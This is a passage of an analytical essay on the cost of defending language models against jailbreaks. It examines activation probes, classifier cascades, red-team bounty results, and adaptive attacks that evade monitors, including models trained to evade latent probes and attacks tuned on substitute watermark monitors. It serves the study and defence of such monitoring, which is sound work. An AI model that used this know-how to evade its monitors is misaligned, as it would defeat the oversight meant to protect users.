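These methods clearly reduce the cost of some kinds of protection. To show that they also improve the slope, a study has to vary the amount of defence and measure how much more the attacker then needs. The studies here vary one side at a time, or compare finished models:

| Study | Attacker's side | Defender's side |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Fixed settings for each attack | Several size limits, no curve of training computation |
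| Sheshadri and colleagues | Fixed settings for each attack | Several training methods |
| Hughes and colleagues | Up to 10,000 tries | One circuit-breaker model |
| Easley and Farquhar | 1/32 to full control of each embedding, and up to ten tries | One trained version of each defence |
| Probe training | One GCG budget | 1 to 64 probe parts, without a growing attack |

The design behind Howe and colleagues' 2% curves would work here with few changes. A developer could apply it to copies of a model saved during latent adversarial training, after checking that each copy is still useful. If ten times the training raised the attacker's computation about sixfold, the slope would be roughly 0.8, and the search that needs less computation would have raised the curve without making it steeper. More than a tenfold rise would put the slope above 1. The test would also need attacks outside the training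 data, including polite rephrasing, because a copy that resists longer GCG searches may still fail against a different kind of attack.

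## Activation probes in deployed systems at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google both use probes to monitor conversations between users and their models. These probes run on every request, so even a small amount of computation adds up, and they must rarely flag harmless users. In January 2026, researchers at both companies published detailed accounts of these monitors, with figures for computation, false positives and missed attacks. The figures show how little computation such a defence can use, but there is much less evidence on how much more it would need if attackers spent more.

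### The cost of reading activations

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation itself, while a probe only multiplies activations that the model has already computed by a list of weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the difference for Google's open Gemma 3 models. In their example, the 27-billion-parameter model has 46 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition for each:

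2 · 46 · 4,096 = 376,832 FLOPs per token

Even the small 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, used as a classifier, needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token (about two per parameter), roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The monitored model needs about 54 billion per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to its compute.

FLOP counts leave out the work of moving activations, which matters most in training. The Anthropic team read activations from every layer and found it faster to recompute them during training than to store and reload them. Kramár and colleagues, who built Google's probes, read a single layer and recommend storing its activations on disk.

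In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes, which need little compute, performed about as well at detection as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Later training methods improved on this result.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Anthropic's probe produces a new score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. The training labels, however, apply only to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared beginning.

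Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first averages the probe's raw score over the latest 16 tokens:

z_t = (1/16) · Σ (w·ψ_(t−j) + b), for j from 0 to 15

ψ is the list of activations from all layers at one token, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Averaging stops a single odd token from triggering the monitor. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, so it stores only one number between tokens.

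The second change gives each position t a weight v_t in the training loss:

loss = Σ v_t · ℓ(y, z_t), where v_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the standard loss for a two-way classifier. In a harmful exchange with three positions scored −4, −4 and 3, the third receives 99.8% of the weight, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the first two as harmless. If the exchange were harmless, the same weights would concentrate the loss on the false alarm at the third position. This weighting suits a monitor that ends the reply as soon as one score is too high.

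The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's systems and whose exchanges were not in the classifiers' training data. With every detector's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and beat a classifier about a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did. Reading fewer layers or leaving out either change to the training made the probe worse.

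About a quarter of the available training data was enough for the probe, and more examples brought no improvement. By contrast, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the original study of Anthropic's safeguards, found that separate classifiers generally detected attacks better when they were larger and trained on more, and more varied, data. A probe therefore offers a lot of protection for very little computation, but a developer who wants more protection soon needs something else. Both results come from fixed collections of attacks, so they show only how detection changes with the defender's resources, not the attacker's.

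### Sending doubtful cases to a larger classifier

Anthropic uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe sees all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is:

C = c₁ + e · c₂

In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the total is C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is almost zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so C = 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier total. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

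Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so it grows in proportion to e, the share of exchanges that the probe escalates. If a defender responds to better attacks by lowering the probe's threshold, the probe escalates more exchanges and the monitoring cost rises. Doubling e from 5.5% to 11% would nearly double that cost.

For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate get no second check. If the probe fails to escalate 1% of attacks and the second stage misses 2% of the rest, the cascade misses about 3%, and improving the second stage can't reduce this below 1%. The probe's escalation threshold therefore has to be low. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system escalated about 110 exchanges for every one it marked for refusal.

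### Four versions of Anthropic's safeguards

Sharma and colleagues trained the first of these safeguards on conversations that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checked the user's input and another the model's output. A prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run it.

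Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first is their own implementation of the original two-classifier design. The second uses one "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. The third is the earlier cascade of two language-model classifiers, and the fourth is the cascade with a probe.

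Paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Relative compute | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
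| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Computation fell 29-fold from the first system to the last, but probes account for only part of this reduction. A newer small model and better engineering had already cut the second-stage classifier's computation to a third. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe cascade would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

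The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The probe cascade's observed vulnerability rate is almost four times lower than the first system's, but the counts are very small. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the 95% interval is 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand attempts for the first system (13 in 695,000) and 0.0001 to 0.028 for the cascade (one in 198,000). These intervals overlap widely, but two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so I also compared them directly. If both were equally vulnerable per attempt, the cascade would account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is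 larger, because attempts by the same person are not independent.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the testers more effective, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers had found none in 569,000 attempts, so the absence of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme doesn't show that a system would withstand stronger attackers.

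The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from a different constitution and a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the first system in the table, but rose compared with the two-classifier cascade.

Anthropic appears to have greatly reduced the computation its defence needs without any clear loss of protection. The four systems can't show how quickly a defender's computation must grow with an attacker's budget, because they differ in design and nobody measured how much more effort an attacker would need for each unit of computation the defender adds.

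### Red-team hours as an attacker's budget

Some published figures for human attackers' hours add up the time of everyone who took part, and others give the time a successful attacker needed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports, which may have inflated the estimate. None of the participants found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put a version online for a week, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It withstood attacks for five days. On the last two days, four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

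AISI has published figures of the second kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold rise in expert effort between two systems. The experts broke the weaker system with a publicly known technique but had to develop a new one for the stronger system. In 2026, The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

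| Test | Hours | Whose time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype | 4,720 | All active participants | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo | 3,700 | 339 participants | One universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's probe cascade | 1,736 | All participants | One high-risk vulnerability |
| Stronger system in AISI's comparison | Over 7 | Expert attackers | Universal jailbreak, biology |
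| GPT-5.5 | 6 | AISI's team | Universal jailbreak, cyber |

Thousands of hours split among many people are not equivalent to one person working for that long. The prototype's active participants averaged about 26 hours each. Testers later found attacks on the two-classifier design that got all eight questions answered. By the testers' own account, these took 27 hours on average, and the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100. Many participants in the first test may therefore have stopped too early.

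The totals also depend on who counts as an attacker. The demo's total of 3,700 hours covers only people who got past the first question. Including all 13,960 visitors raises it to more than 10,000 hours.

Even on the narrower count, the demo produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up at that rate, and the rate is constant, there is a 63% chance of finding none in the 1,736 hours spent on the probe cascade. Finding none was therefore more likely than not even if the cascade was only as strong as the system in the demo. This comparison is rough because the questions and rules were different.

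How much an attacker can achieve in an hour also depends on what they know. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and the ability to switch off some protections during testing. An outsider would probably take much longer. Participants in Anthropic's demo had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't update its classifiers during the week. A real attacker would have neither advantage. Automation, by contrast, reduces the hours needed. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, and it takes less of an attacker's time but more computation and queries.

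In the later figures for OpenAI's models, attack times stay within a few hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports an attack time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot in May, probably from the same test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's attack, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

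OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber misuse with its next model, GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The newer Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training of the model itself. A refusal rate on a fixed set of tests also doesn't measure how long a new attack would take to develop.

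The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 cover different domains, so they are not evidence that defences have stopped improving. The first is for biology, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas, and the second is for cyber misuse, where harmful requests closely resemble legitimate work. Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. Davies puts the time needed to jailbreak recent models at about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others.

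### Several detectors in layers

Combining detectors that make different mistakes is the case in which defence cost could grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget.

Suppose an attack attempt succeeds with probability p when there are no detectors. If k detectors each independently miss a fraction q of the attempts that would have succeeded, the probability of success falls to p · q^k, because an attempt must get past all of them. For small p, the attacker then needs q^(−k) times as many attempts.

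To cancel out an A-fold increase in tries, the defender needs q^(−k) = A. Solving for k and multiplying by the cost c of one detector gives:

D = c · ln A / ln(1/q)

With q at 10%, one detector offsets a tenfold increase in the attacker's budget, and three offset a thousandfold increase. The defence-cost exponent therefore falls towards zero as budgets grow.

The result depends on the detectors being independent. The following table gives an invented example in which each detector misses 10% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless requests. The third column assumes that 1% of attacks look harmless to every detector, and that the detectors are independent on the rest.

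| Detectors | Factor on tries, fully independent | Factor on tries, 1% missed by all | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 93 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.4% |

Shared misses have little effect at first, but they limit the factor to 100. Adding a third detector less than doubles the factor and adding a fourth barely increases it, though each takes as many resources as the first.

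Anthropic's results suggest that a probe differs enough from a separate classifier to make using both worthwhile. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores had a lower rank correlation than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also reduced attack success much more than combining two separate classifiers, although the probe adds almost no compute. But a lower correlation does not establish that the detectors are independent, and it is measured across all scores, while the derivation depends on how often both detectors miss the same attack.

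The probe and the classifiers may miss some of the same attacks, because Cunningham and colleagues trained them on the same artificial conversations and another classifier supplied the probe's labels. Any kind of attack missing from those conversations could get past both. Software errors can also defeat every layer at once. In the test of the prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

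Sharma and colleagues also tested layered defences on a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% after the input classifier was added, and 0.5% after the output classifier was added as well. The input classifier cut the success rate by a factor of seven, and the output classifier cut it by a further factor of four. Correlated errors could explain the smaller second reduction, but so could a weaker output classifier, and the study gives no result for the output classifier alone.

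False positives are a smaller problem for layered detectors than shared misses are. The false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of detectors, while each added detector cuts missed attacks by a constant factor. A developer who wants four detectors to flag only 0.1% of harmless requests between them has to limit each to about 0.025%. If this raised the share of attacks each detector misses from 10% to 15%, the attacker would still need about 2,000 times as many tries, down from 10,000 times. Anthropic avoids most of the problem by averaging the detectors' scores and applying a single threshold to the average.

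False positives also most affect users whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. The problem is larger for cyber safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened the "safety margin" of its cyber classifiers, so they also block many low-risk requests from security professionals. Better classifiers can reduce false positives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that classifier triggers on the benchmark FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measures of resistance to attacks.

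### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used their findings when it added probes to Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these read only the prompt, not the reply as the model writes it.

The main difficulty for probes on Gemini was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the long prompts in the harmless test set averaged more than 900,000. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long harmless prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe 59% of the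 time. Some probes that used the highest score flagged 44% to 82% of long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average of the scores in each window, and takes the highest average. After training only on short prompts, the probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts.

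Training on long prompts instead took 22 times the resources, largely because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The resulting probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. A design found by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, reached 2.53% without training on long prompts. Better design therefore achieved most of what the extra training could, much as better training recipes reduced the computation that robust image classifiers needed.

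The researchers compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to judge the same prompts. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
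| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Adaptively written attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks and much worse on adaptively written attacks. For the adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a longer story, and a second model checked that the resulting answers were still harmful.

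The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Under an earlier weighting of 50 to one, the probe had a lower error than Flash (0.88% compared with 1.32%). But this required a stricter threshold, which cut false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% and raised the share of adaptively written attacks that the probe missed from 42% to 70%. Which detector is better therefore depends partly on how heavily the developer weights false alarms.

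A cascade of the probe and Flash did better than either detector alone. The system accepted the probe's decision when its score was very low or very high and sent the rest to Flash. Flash handled 8% of cases in the main result, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The cascade had a lower error than Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because the probe's confident decisions were more accurate than Flash's. A defender who has reached that point needs a better detector to reduce errors further. The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact position of that point is uncertain.

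If every adaptively written attack had the same chance of getting past the probe on each try, a miss rate of 42% would multiply the number of tries an attacker needs by only about 2.4. For Flash, the factor would be about five. Three probes as good as the selected one would together offset a tenfold increase in tries if they were independent, and running them would still take almost no compute. But probes that read the same activations and learn from the same examples are unlikely to be independent, so layering them isn't necessarily effective just because each takes little compute to run.

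Kramár and colleagues also gave the attacker up to ten rounds. In tests on 100 harmful requests, a language model wrote an attack, learned whether it had passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer, and tried again. Starting from scratch each time, without feedback, worked better for the same number of attempts. AlphaEvolve then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%, but independent attempts still did better. This attacker gained from extra rounds only because they gave it more chances, whereas the agent that attacked Beam used feedback well. A stronger attacker might therefore gain much more from the same number of rounds. Even against this weaker attacker, Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

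## Activation probes against attackers who adapt to them

Google's probe for Gemini caught known jailbreaks far more reliably than adaptively written attacks. A probe's miss rate is an average over a test set of existing attacks, but an attacker needs only one kind that gets through. Suppose a probe misses 10 of 1,000 test attacks, and all ten use the same style. Its measured miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who works out which style passes gets through almost every time.

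*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What a fair test has to state

A probe's test results mean little without a description of what the attacker knows. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) specifies an attacker who submits published jailbreaks and never optimises against the detector. The detector is allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts, or 1% in a stricter version of the test. An adaptive attacker can also use published jailbreaks, so success rates from such a test are a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

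How much an attacker knows about a monitor is separate from how much feedback they get from it. An attacker may know exactly how the monitor works without ever seeing its decisions, or may know nothing about it and still learn from every blocked reply. Researchers should also report the attacker's budget and whether the defender may refit the probe afterwards, because the side that moves last usually looks better. A probe refitted on successful attacks will catch nearly all of them when tested on those same attacks, but the result may be very different if the attacker then searches again.

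An attack should count as successful only if it both evades the probe and gets a harmful answer. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) shows why, with three small models. When the attacker adapted to a learned monitor, the monitor never raised an alarm, but the attacks produced the harmful behaviour only 7% of the time on one model and never on the other two. Counting evasion alone would make the monitor look like a complete failure, even though evading it made the jailbreak fail almost every time.

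A probe can also lose much of its accuracy while the attack keeps working. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B caught every ordinary prompt injection at a 5% false positive rate, but only 47.5% of those from an attacker with full knowledge of the probe. If tries were independent, such an attacker would need about two tries per success. The same attacks lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60%. This supports combining monitors that use different inputs, though the test included no attempts to evade both at once.

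### A better detector at almost no extra cost

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, broke one activation-based detector and built another. JBShield, the older detector, had a reported attack success rate of zero in some settings. On Llama 3 8B, attacks adapted to it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the strongest setting. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt did not help. When the attack was rerun on each recalibrated version, it succeeded 44% to 64% of the time, with no downward trend.

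Their replacement measures how closely the activations align with the model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space linked to refusing requests. It does this at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then computes how far these numbers lie from those of typical harmless prompts and typical harmful ones, allowing for how much each number normally varies:

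M = min(distance to harmless, distance to harmful)

The detector flags a prompt when M is large, which means the prompt resembles neither group. Plain harmful requests can pass because the model's own training should make it refuse them. A jailbreak has to suppress refusal and resemble a harmless prompt, and these aims pull the activations in opposite directions.

The attack that had beaten JBShield never succeeded against the new detector. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded on 7% of requests and used 515 search steps on average, 13 times as many as against JBShield. That factor depends heavily on the search's 600-step limit, because most attacks used nearly all the steps and still failed. Successful attacks took 181 steps on average, which suggests that attacks on the easy requests succeeded early, but a longer search would be needed to tell whether the success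 rate had levelled off.

The worst case is also worse than 7%. The detector caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a general attack not tailored to the detector. An attacker may do better with PAIR than with the tailored attack, though the study doesn't report how many of the missed prompts would have produced harmful answers. The adaptive tests used a false positive rate of 5%, far above the 0.1% at which Anthropic compared its detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of the attack designed for JBShield fell from 100% to 81%.

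The new detector needs about 20 calibration prompts of each kind and adds almost no computation. Its advantage comes from a better design, so the comparison doesn't show what either design would achieve with a larger budget.

### Probing the start of the reply

A probe that reads only the prompt classifies it before the model begins to answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes reading activations during the first few tokens of the reply instead, mainly to catch prefilling attacks.

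The theoretical argument concerns defences that intervene when activations at one layer fall outside a benign reference region. Such a defence can't detect an attack whose activations stay inside the region, even if it checks at every token. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that any text prompt can reach the region and still get a harmful answer, or how much search that would take. The argument also applies to a probe that reads one layer at the start of the reply, so it can't establish on its own that reading later is safer.

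Mitra tested response-time probing against adaptive attacks, but added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper had reported that on Llama the probe caught every attack of two adaptive kinds but only 65% of variants chosen with the probe in mind, which still succeeded 30% of the time. On Mistral, it had reported that the probe detected no adaptive variants. These figures are not evidence for or against response-time probing, and testing it against adaptive attackers will require a new experiment.

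### A monitor with a secret key

Keeping an ordinary probe's weights secret gives little protection when the attacker has a copy of the underlying model. The probe uses a direction that already separates harmful from harmless activations, so anyone who trains another probe on the same model will find a similar direction. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the direction at random and training the model to use it.

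The provider generates a random direction w from a secret key. It then fine-tunes the model so that its activations h_t point towards w when it writes harmful content and away from w when it writes harmless content. With c_t for the cosine between h_t and w, the training loss sums these terms over tokens:

harmful reply: KL_t − λ · r_t · c_t

harmless reply: KL_t + λ · r_t · c_t

KL_t measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's, so it discourages changes in what the model writes. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 because harmful content usually becomes more explicit later in a reply. In use, the monitor averages c_t over the reply, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold.

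An attacker who copies the whole procedure with a different key learns little about the direction that the provider monitors, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Aremu and colleagues tested monitors on Qwen2.5-7B against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites prompts. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. In the adaptive version, the attacker practised on a substitute for the real monitor.

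| Monitor | Ordinary AutoDAN | Adaptive AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Practising on a substitute made the attack more effective against the ordinary probe, as expected from the argument about shared directions, but less effective against the watermark. An attacker who could choose would therefore use the version without practice against the watermark, evading it 68% of the time. The other monitors are evaded 88% to 93% of the time at their worst, so the watermark's advantage is much smaller than it appears in the last column. This comparison is rough because the rates cover only harmful replies, and the two versions of the attack may not produce equally many.

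The watermark also reduced scores on most of the seven ability tests, with the largest drop, 2.2 percentage points, on a programming test. This reduction affects every user, and an ordinary probe avoids it.

### What more computation gains against a secret key

Attacks that evaded one key also evaded a different key 37% of the time on average (range 24% to 59%). Aremu and colleagues then required attacks to evade four substitute monitors at once, each with its own key. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 did so. Six of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth key that the attacker had not used, about the same rate as when attacks had to evade only one key.

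If evading each key is an independent event, testing candidates against more substitute keys would not improve an attacker's chance against the real one. About one candidate in 2,800 would evade eight substitute keys, and it would still have a 37% chance of evading the real key. A defender would then have no reason to spend more as attackers' offline computation grew. But the 37% estimate comes from only 16 candidates, and its 95% interval runs from 18% to 61%. Aremu and colleagues also suspect that some replies produce a weak signal under any key. If so, testing against more substitute keys should increasingly select those replies, and more computation would help the attacker.

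These results cover attackers who know the method, have the original model and can send the watermarked model any number of prompts, but never see the monitor's verdicts. Verdicts would give an attacker information about the real key, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about how well the watermark would hold up if attackers could see them. A service that cuts off flagged replies reveals a verdict each time, so the results apply instead to a monitor that silently records suspicious replies for later review. Such a monitor can lead to a ban or a better defence, but the harmful reply still reaches the user. A ban also reveals something about the verdicts, although later and less precisely than cutting off a reply.

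Fine-tuning the watermarked model took about 4 GPU-hours, and optimising the adaptive attacks took about 14. Both are totals for one experimental run with fixed budgets, so they don't measure how much defence compute is needed to offset a given amount of attack compute.

### What refitting needs

A defender can also let some attacks through, collect them and refit the probe on them. Refitting takes little computation, but the right examples are hard to get.

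Refitting a probe after an ordinary model update doesn't even need labels. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them again after updating the models. Quantization caused a large loss of accuracy in 1.9% of cases, and fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it, because the distinction between harmful and harmless was still present in the activations and had only moved.

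An attacker who adapts looks for inputs where the distinction fails, so realigning on ordinary traffic is unlikely to help. The model itself can also learn to evade a probe. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that models can be trained to evade a fixed probe, but that the evasion mostly works only against the probe design used in training. A probe can keep up with the model if the developer refits it throughout training, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but in that setting the developer can collect new activations at every step.

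A defender may need very few examples if they are the right ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that read text instead of activations. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy. After fine-tuning on these, the best classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for unseen variants of them. The average success rate after fine-tuning was 12% without the generated attacks and about 1.3% with all of them. Computation can therefore replace many labelled examples, but the defender still needs a first example from which to generate the rest.

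Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. That may be hard, because an attack that evades the monitor looks like ordinary traffic. Suppose one exchange in a million is a successful evasion, and a slower, more accurate check reviews a random 1% of traffic. For every 100 million exchanges, the check would review a million and find one evasion.

Paying people to find vulnerabilities is also expensive when the defence is strong. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's probe cascade, 1,736 hours of work produced one high-risk vulnerability. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, finding it would cost about $174,000. Refitting a probe would cost very little by comparison.

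### Costs over repeated rounds

Suppose each round begins with a new kind of evasion and ends when the defender has refitted the probe to catch it. The defender's total cost over R rounds is:

D = Σ (n · h_r + c), for r from 1 to R

Here n is the number of labelled examples needed, h_r is the cost of finding and labelling each example in round r, and c is the cost of refitting and checking for new false positives. If n, h_r and c stay the same, total cost grows linearly with the number of rounds.

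How defence cost grows with the attacker's budget also depends on how many rounds that budget allows. If each new evasion takes the attacker the same effort, ten times the budget allows ten times as many rounds, and defence cost grows in proportion to the budget, giving a defence-cost exponent of 1. If every refit doubles the effort needed to find the next evasion, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the budget.

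Whether the defender also gains from this depends on where its examples come from. The table shows an invented case where the attacker's first evasion takes 10 hours and the defender spends 5 hours per round on labelling and refitting. In the last column, the defender has to find each evasion before the attacker does, and finding it takes the defender as much effort as it takes the attacker.

| Attacker's total hours | Evasions equally hard, found in traffic | Each twice as hard, found in traffic | Each twice as hard, defender searches |
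|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 660 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 5,155 |

Finding evasions in traffic takes the defender few hours because the attacker does the searching, but at least one attack succeeds in every round. That may be acceptable for spam, but Peng and colleagues note that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause substantial harm. A defender who can't accept any successful attack has to find evasions before the attacker does, and the defender's effort then rises roughly in proportion to the attacker's, even though each refit works well.

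The defender's work can also grow faster than the number of rounds. To keep the probe from forgetting old attacks, the defender may refit it on every example collected so far. If each past round adds 0.01 hours to the next refit, then after 500 rounds each refit takes longer than the 5 hours of labelling, and total refitting time grows with the square of the number of rounds. Refitting on a sample of the old examples would limit this. False positives are harder to limit, because each new kind of attack may resemble some harmless requests. A simple probe may also run out of capacity. Cunningham and colleagues found that more of the same training data did not improve their probe, and if new kinds of data also stop helping, further refits will not keep the attacker's success rate down.

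There is little evidence that evasion gets harder with each refit. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* describes a defence that retrained a small model for three rounds, with new attacks each time, and still failed against a fresh attack. The longest contest is in a related problem, detecting hidden AI training runs from hardware measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the defender refitted a classifier over five rounds. After the first round, it caught 100% of the strategies it had trained on and 59% to 100% of those it had not. In the last round, when the attacker had full access to the previous classifier, the refitted version again caught 100% of known strategies but only 43% to 87% of new ones. The attacker's access had increased, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that later refits generalised better.

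### The missing measurements

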